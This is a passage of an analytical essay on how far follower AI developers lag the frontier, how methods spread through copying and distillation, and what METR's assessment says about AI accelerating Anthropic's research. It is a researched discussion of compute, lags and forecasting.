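These lags measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes them from the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. The two are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did. A follower that can't get more compute and relies on threefold yearly efficiency gains would need about ten months to close a 2.5-fold gap that the leader covered in four.

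The 2.5-fold factor combines differences in compute with differences in efficiency, so it is not a measure of secret methods. If the leader used ten times the compute, a 2.5-fold gap in effective compute would mean the follower was four times as efficient. Followers may well be more efficient in practice. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, although it calls the second figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the index against GPT-5's 150, apparently with a ninth to a twelfth of the compute.

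Moonshot may not have developed better methods itself, since a follower can copy methods and learn from the leader's model. Release dates also distort the comparison. If a company tests a finished model for three months before releasing it, the measured lag is three months shorter than the company's real lead.

### How methods spread

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, asks whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference. These developers can read papers and study released models, hire researchers who know how a rival works, or reconstruct a method from what the rival has revealed. They can also use the rival's model to generate training data.

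Knowing that something is possible can be enough to start a successful imitation. In 2021, academics produced RoseTTAFold, a protein-structure model, within seven months of learning the broad design of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. It scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 had scored 90%, and it probably used less than half the compute. After OpenAI announced o1, several companies released reasoning models within months.

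Ho doubts that such copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A follower that understood a new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader kept improving. It would also have to find out which details matter. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't let them skip most of the research.

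Leading developers and their smaller rivals also copy from each other. Some researchers have moved from OpenAI to the smaller French company Mistral AI, while others leave poorly equipped universities for the leading companies. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The leaders can also read the papers and inspect the open-weight models that smaller rivals publish.

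Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, helps followers more than leaders. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges, or about 100 billion tokens if each exchange was roughly 10,000 tokens long. By comparison, DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to pass much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. Google has a similar complaint. According to Fast Company Middle East, someone prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times to work out what made it so capable.

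It is unclear how much compute distillation saves. Epoch AI cites Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed similar ones with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation can make a tenfold gap several times smaller but not close it. Small distilled models lose some of the original model's ability. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics contest, while its distilled versions scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Developers still need their own trial-and-error training to get strong reasoning on a wide range of tasks. The leading developer can block distillation by keeping its best model private or selling it only to selected customers.

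*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a paper from MIT (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), lists three other barriers: secret algorithms, proprietary data, and methods that work only with one firm's combination of models, hardware and surrounding software. Secrecy is probably the weakest, since departing staff can explain an idea but can't legally take a dataset. A method built around particular hardware may be of little use to a rival even if the inventor publishes it. DeepSeek's work on slow connections between chips, for instance, was less useful to companies with faster connections.

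### Whether small budgets catch up

Fogelson and colleagues ask what happens in the long run if one developer's budget stays constant while another's grows exponentially. Better hardware multiplies what both can do by g_h a year, and better methods and data by g_a. The frontier developer's growing investment adds a further factor g_i. If both start with effective compute C₀, then after t years they have

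C(small) = (g_h g_a)ᵗ C₀

C(frontier) = (g_i g_h g_a)ᵗ C₀

The ratio between them grows without limit, but the difference in performance may still disappear. A performance measure is called "meek" if the difference always shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't.

They prove that every measure with a ceiling is meek, provided that more compute never lowers it. Both developers approach the ceiling, so the gap between them disappears. A measure without a ceiling is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), assuming its growth is reasonably regular. If performance equals log(log C), the gap settles at a constant. The logarithm of each developer's compute grows in proportion to time, so the ratio of the two logarithms becomes fixed. The performance gap is the logarithm of that ratio, so it becomes fixed too.

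Often the same ability has one measure of each kind:

| Ability | The small developer catches up on | The frontier developer stays ahead on |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Share of correct answers | Number of nines in its reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on) |
| Playing a game | Win rate against a fixed opponent | Playing strength, if the game has no limit to it |
| Completing tasks | Success rate on tasks of a fixed length | Length of task it completes half the time |

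Chess illustrates the second row. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so extra compute no longer matters for beating people, but a more powerful computer can still beat the smartphone.

For the third row, suppose a task has n steps and the model fails at each with probability ε. It completes the task with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so it succeeds half the time on tasks of about ln 2/ε steps. The error rate is meek because it can't fall below zero, but this task length can grow without limit.

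The long run can be very far off. In this invented example, the small developer's effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year (1.5-fold from hardware and threefold from methods) and the frontier developer's 15-fold. The removable part of the loss starts at 1 and falls as a power of effective compute, with the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to a modern transformer. Task length starts at one hour and is inversely proportional to the removable loss.

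| Years | Removable loss, small | Removable loss, frontier | Difference in loss | Task length, small | Task length, frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 2 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 4 hours | 12 hours |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 16 hours | 154 hours |

The gap in loss widens for about five years and then starts to shrink, while the gap in task length never stops growing. Real task lengths have grown much faster than these figures, so only the direction of the figures is informative.

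The model assumes that both developers benefit equally from better methods. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that the small developer will improve more slowly if the leaders keep their discoveries secret. On a meek measure, it still catches up eventually, though later, as long as its effective compute keeps growing exponentially.

Gains that grow with compute, such as those Gundlach and colleagues found, favour the frontier developer even when every method is public, so they would lengthen the delay. Within the range they tested, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target loss fell. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which shares four of its five authors with that study, argues that its conclusion still holds when progress depends on scale, because such progress acts like faster growth in the frontier developer's investment.

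That is correct in the limit, but the delay could last longer than any particular competition. Suppose methods improve only 1.5-fold a year for the small developer in the example, as one summary of the LSTM and transformer experiments suggests for small training runs. The difference in loss then peaks at 0.42, twice the previous maximum, after about seven years, and is still 0.21 after 20 years.

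There is little direct evidence yet on whether new methods favour large training runs among recent models. When Mertens and his co-authors let the value of compute change over time, their estimate for a tenfold increase in compute rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last. This rise is consistent with new methods favouring large runs, but it was not statistically significant.

Which measure matters depends on what customers and governments care about. If a model becomes dangerous once it can reliably guide a novice through making a weapon, small developers will eventually reach that threshold, and restricting their compute only delays them. If a contract always goes to the best model, the frontier developer keeps winning it even if its lead is tiny. A company that sells a fixed level of performance has much less protection from competitors. Epoch AI found that open models small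 enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

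## Anthropic's use of AI to find better methods

Until recently, people found nearly all the better methods, and a rival could catch up by reading their papers or hiring them. If AI systems take over much of this research, the developer with the best model may also find new methods fastest, and its lead could grow without any extra chips. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the main evidence on whether this has begun, concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. However, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Researchers also still need compute to test the ideas AI helps them produce.

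### What METR could examine

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

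Anthropic gave METR an unusual amount of internal data. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of it, which includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and in later training by trial and error
- figures for training compute, chip utilisation, headcount and spending on AI agents
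- code output and staff surveys
- about 15 interviews with key staff

Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between improving capabilities and safety work. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's own test results. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of these models finished training between July and October.

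### Twice the earlier pace

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how many points Anthropic's models gained per year before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models to include. It also assumes a particular distribution of question difficulty. Other distributions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One explanation is that the index had scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Another is that other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

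METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. These are the main estimates:

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, index including all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR, main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| METR, overall judgement for October 2026 | about 2 |

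METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is based on judgement rather than a statistical interval, and not everyone on the team agreed with the central estimate. Anthropic's September figure is a lower bound, so it is compatible with METR's. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 to the unreleased models that METR added. With only the public models, one large jump in spring 2026 could explain most of the change, but the newer internal models make a lasting increase in pace more likely.

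The earlier rate may have been unusually low, which would make ordinary progress later look like acceleration. METR compares the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, and says there are reasons to think Anthropic progressed slowly in its early years. The index consists of tasks with answers that a program or a marking guide can check. Developers can train models directly on such tasks, and it isn't clear how far the gains carry over to open-ended work. METR says the index could also err in the opposite direction, because it has sometimes understated the growth in models' practical impact.

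Some of the increase may instead come from reasoning training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. But Anthropic released its first model with extended reasoning in February 2025, eight months before the break in METR's analysis, so the arrival of reasoning raised the earlier rate that METR uses for comparison. Reasoning training could still explain part of the later acceleration if it improved a great deal after October 2025.

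### How much AI contributed

METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so the extra progress must have come from better methods, better data or other changes in how Anthropic trains its models. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI.

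According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR in an interview that colleagues had skipped some experiments when programming a single idea took one or two days. With AI doing much of the programming, they now try far more ideas. AI works mostly as an assistant. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

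Staff who used the most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had put the figure for Claude Mythos 5 at about half that. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal polls answered by clicking an emoji. A person may also work 12 times faster on the tasks AI can do but still wait weeks for a training run.

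Records of code give a less subjective measure. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculates that coding agents alone at least doubled a researcher's total output. His calculation assumes that the code is no wordier than before and that each line is worth as much, which is doubtful when AI writes most of it. Other METR staff disagree with his conclusion.

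Even people close to the subject had not expected such a large effect. METR thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The published version leaves out estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of what might slow progress. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it.

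ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". He acknowledged that withholding them makes METR's work harder to check.

If McCandlish is right, Anthropic has an advantage that a rival could partly copy from a description. A method, unlike chips or a private dataset, can lose its value once a competitor learns that it exists. A rival could learn where to look even from a figure showing how fast one kind of training had improved. The redactions don't show how large the advantage is, however, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and had reason to protect even modest secrets.

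Outsiders can't settle the matter from the published report. thezvi infers that METR had a stronger case than it could make in public. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The redacted evidence might therefore make the acceleration look larger, smaller or just harder to measure.

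Anthropic's earlier public statements show why outside checking matters. In a risk report published in August, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's view that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

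The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a model crosses it if overall progress is, or is about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. The answer partly depends on the baseline,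 because the fastest sustained rate could be higher than the average from March 2024 to October 2025.

### Testing ideas takes compute

An AI system can propose a thousand changes to a training procedure in an afternoon. To find out which of them work, someone has to train models with them, and that uses chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt to describe this:

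rate of progress in methods ∝ W^0.55 × R^0.45

W is the amount of research work done by people and AI together, and R is the compute available for research. Doubling both doubles the rate of progress. Doubling W alone multiplies it by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, because the extra ideas have to be tested on the same chips.

The formula can also be used to calculate how much more research would have to contribute to produce a given acceleration. *Rosetta Stone* estimates that, for leading models, better methods and data contributed 0.297 units of capability a year and growing training compute contributed 0.253, for a total of 0.55. If the same split once applied to Anthropic, and the total doubled to 1.10 while training compute still contributed 0.253, methods and data would have to contribute 0.847, or 2.9 times as much as before.

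| Overall acceleration | Acceleration in methods and data | Increase in research work if research compute is fixed | Increase in research work if research compute grows equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 17 | 4.7 |

By these rough numbers, the staff polls and METR's much lower estimate are less contradictory than they look. With fixed research compute, doubling researchers' output, which is Kwa's minimum, would make overall progress 1.25 times as fast. The twelvefold gain that staff reported, even if accurate, would make it only 2.6 times as fast. Those results are close to the ends of METR's range.

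Tadepalli argues that research compute probably grew, because a company with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to buy them more chips. He calculates that AI's share of the acceleration would then fall below 50%. If W and R grow by the same factor, W accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

He infers what Anthropic did from what it had reason to do, without figures to confirm it. METR, which had access to non-public compute data, stated confidently that training compute did not grow faster. That doesn't settle the question either, because research compute also includes experiments.

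There is also more than one sensible way to assign the credit, as there was with the Shapley shares. If W and R both double, the rate of progress doubles. Without the extra research work, it would have risen to only 1.37 times its old level, which removes 63% of the gain. Without the extra compute, it would have risen to 1.46 times, which removes 54%. These percentages add up to more than 100 because each input makes the other more useful. And if Anthropic bought the chips only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was indirectly responsible for the whole gain. A government that wants to slow research down could do so by limiting either input, which is why Tadepalli thinks his result favours rules that restrict research compute.

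A broader version of this idea came up in the discussion of Erdil and Besiroglu's study of image recognition: the argument that researchers found better methods mainly because growing compute let them run more and larger experiments every year. Greenblatt's formula gives this argument some support. Under the formula, if research compute grows 4.5-fold in a year, as training compute has, the rate of progress nearly doubles, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.

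But the formula gives slightly more weight to research work than to compute, and the people and systems that choose the experiments affect how much a developer learns from them. A developer may also use thousands of chip-hours to find a method, as Prime Intellect's agents did for a 2% gain in the speedrun, and a rival that reads the code can get the same gain without repeating the search. So even when compute is the main cause of algorithmic progress, the methods it produces may not give a developer the lasting advantage that owning chips does.

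### Whether faster research keeps getting faster

Cotra warns in the subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better methods provide more and better AI researchers, which speeds up the search for the next method. But researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so each new gain takes more work.

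Greenblatt's formula needs one more term to include both effects. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, and suppose that the difficulty of finding further improvements grows as A^β:

growth rate of A ∝ W^0.55 × R^0.45 / A^β

Suppose also that AI does almost all the research and that W is proportional to A, because doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With research compute fixed, the growth rate is then proportional to A^(0.55 − β), so progress speeds up if β is below 0.55 and slows down if it is above.

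Past progress gives a rough idea of β. Suppose research compute grew 4.5-fold a year while efficiency grew at a steady rate. The growing inputs must then have just offset the growing difficulty. If efficiency rose threefold a year and the amount of human research stayed the same,

β = 0.45 × ln 4.5 / ln 3 = 0.62

If the amount of human research doubled every year as well, β is higher, because more input was needed for the same progress. The result is quite sensitive to the rate of efficiency growth:

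| Past efficiency growth per year | β if human research was constant | β if human research doubled yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.67 | 2.61 |
| 3-fold | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| 6-fold | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| 10-fold | 0.29 | 0.46 |

If algorithmic efficiency has been improving threefold a year, research with a fixed stock of chips would slow down even with unlimited help from AI. At tenfold it would speed up, and at sixfold it could go either way. The disagreement over how fast algorithms have improved therefore leaves it unclear whether AI research can accelerate without more chips. Tadepalli's simulations showed the same sensitivity, with the true rate of efficiency progress as the largest source of uncertainty.

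The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. Better methods may produce more capable AI researchers as well as more of them, which would raise the threshold for β. But AI researchers also run on chips, so running them leaves a developer with fixed compute less for experiments.

Methods that work best at large scale make it harder for progress to continue with fixed compute. Part of the efficiency growth in the table came from applying such methods in ever larger training runs, and that part disappears once the runs stop growing. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest gains of roughly 1.5-fold a year at small scale, and at that rate β is far above the threshold. In the extreme model from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms stop helping once they catch up with the available compute.

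Fixed compute would also affect which methods researchers find. When AI supplies more ideas than the chips can test, researchers may be tempted to run 100 small experiments instead of one at full scale, and small experiments can miss a method like the transformer.

This doesn't mean that Anthropic will soon run into a limit, because its compute isn't fixed. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or research compute would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, since its understanding of the possible limits changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the details.

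One year of faster progress isn't enough to show that the process sustains itself. If research compute is still growing 4.5-fold a year, the extra chips could keep progress accelerating for a while even with β above 0.55. AI was also probably not the main cause of the initial acceleration in late 2025. A better test would be whether progress keeps accelerating when research compute grows more slowly. Outsiders would need some of the figures Anthropic redacted to run that test.

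### What a lag is worth when progress speeds up

Open-weight models recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that a fixed lag in months becomes a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a four-month lag is a 2.5-fold gap in effective compute. If the leader and its follower both progress twice as fast, effective compute grows 225-fold (15²) a year, and the same lag becomes a 6.1-fold gap.

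| Pace relative to the earlier rate | Yearly growth in effective compute | Gap for a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 1.3 | 34-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 2 | 225-fold | 6.1-fold |
| 3 | 3,375-fold | 15-fold |

The argument works only if the lag stays the same in months, and faster progress could shorten it. If the gap in effective compute stayed at 2.5-fold instead, doubling the pace of progress would cut the lag to two months and leave the leader no further ahead. Whether the lag shrinks depends on its cause. A lag caused by the time needed to build a data centre or finish a three-month training run would stay nearly fixed, since these take about as long as before. A lag caused by working out how a rival's method functions should shrink when the follower also has AI to help with its research.

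A leader can gain much more if the follower doesn't speed up at all. Suppose the leader starts four months ahead and doubles its pace, while the follower continues at the original pace. After a year, the gap in effective compute has grown from 2.5-fold to 37-fold. The leader passed the follower's present level eight months earlier, so the lag as usually measured has doubled. But the follower needs 16 months to reach the leader's present level at its slower pace.

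For that to happen, the leader would have to keep rivals from using the tools that speed up its research. Anthropic can do so for a while by using a model internally before selling access to it. If the staff polls are roughly right about the ratio between models, the newest internal model was twice as useful as Mythos 5. With research compute fixed, a company that had only Mythos 5 would then find better methods about two thirds as fast as one that had the newer model. This advantage lasts only until rivals get a model as good, and other developers are building their own. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

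Faster progress also makes a short period of secrecy more valuable. If Anthropic uses a model for three months before releasing it, and progress is twice as fast as before, Anthropic makes as much progress in those three months as it used to make in six. A rival or government that judges Anthropic by its public models would then underestimate its lead by twice as much.
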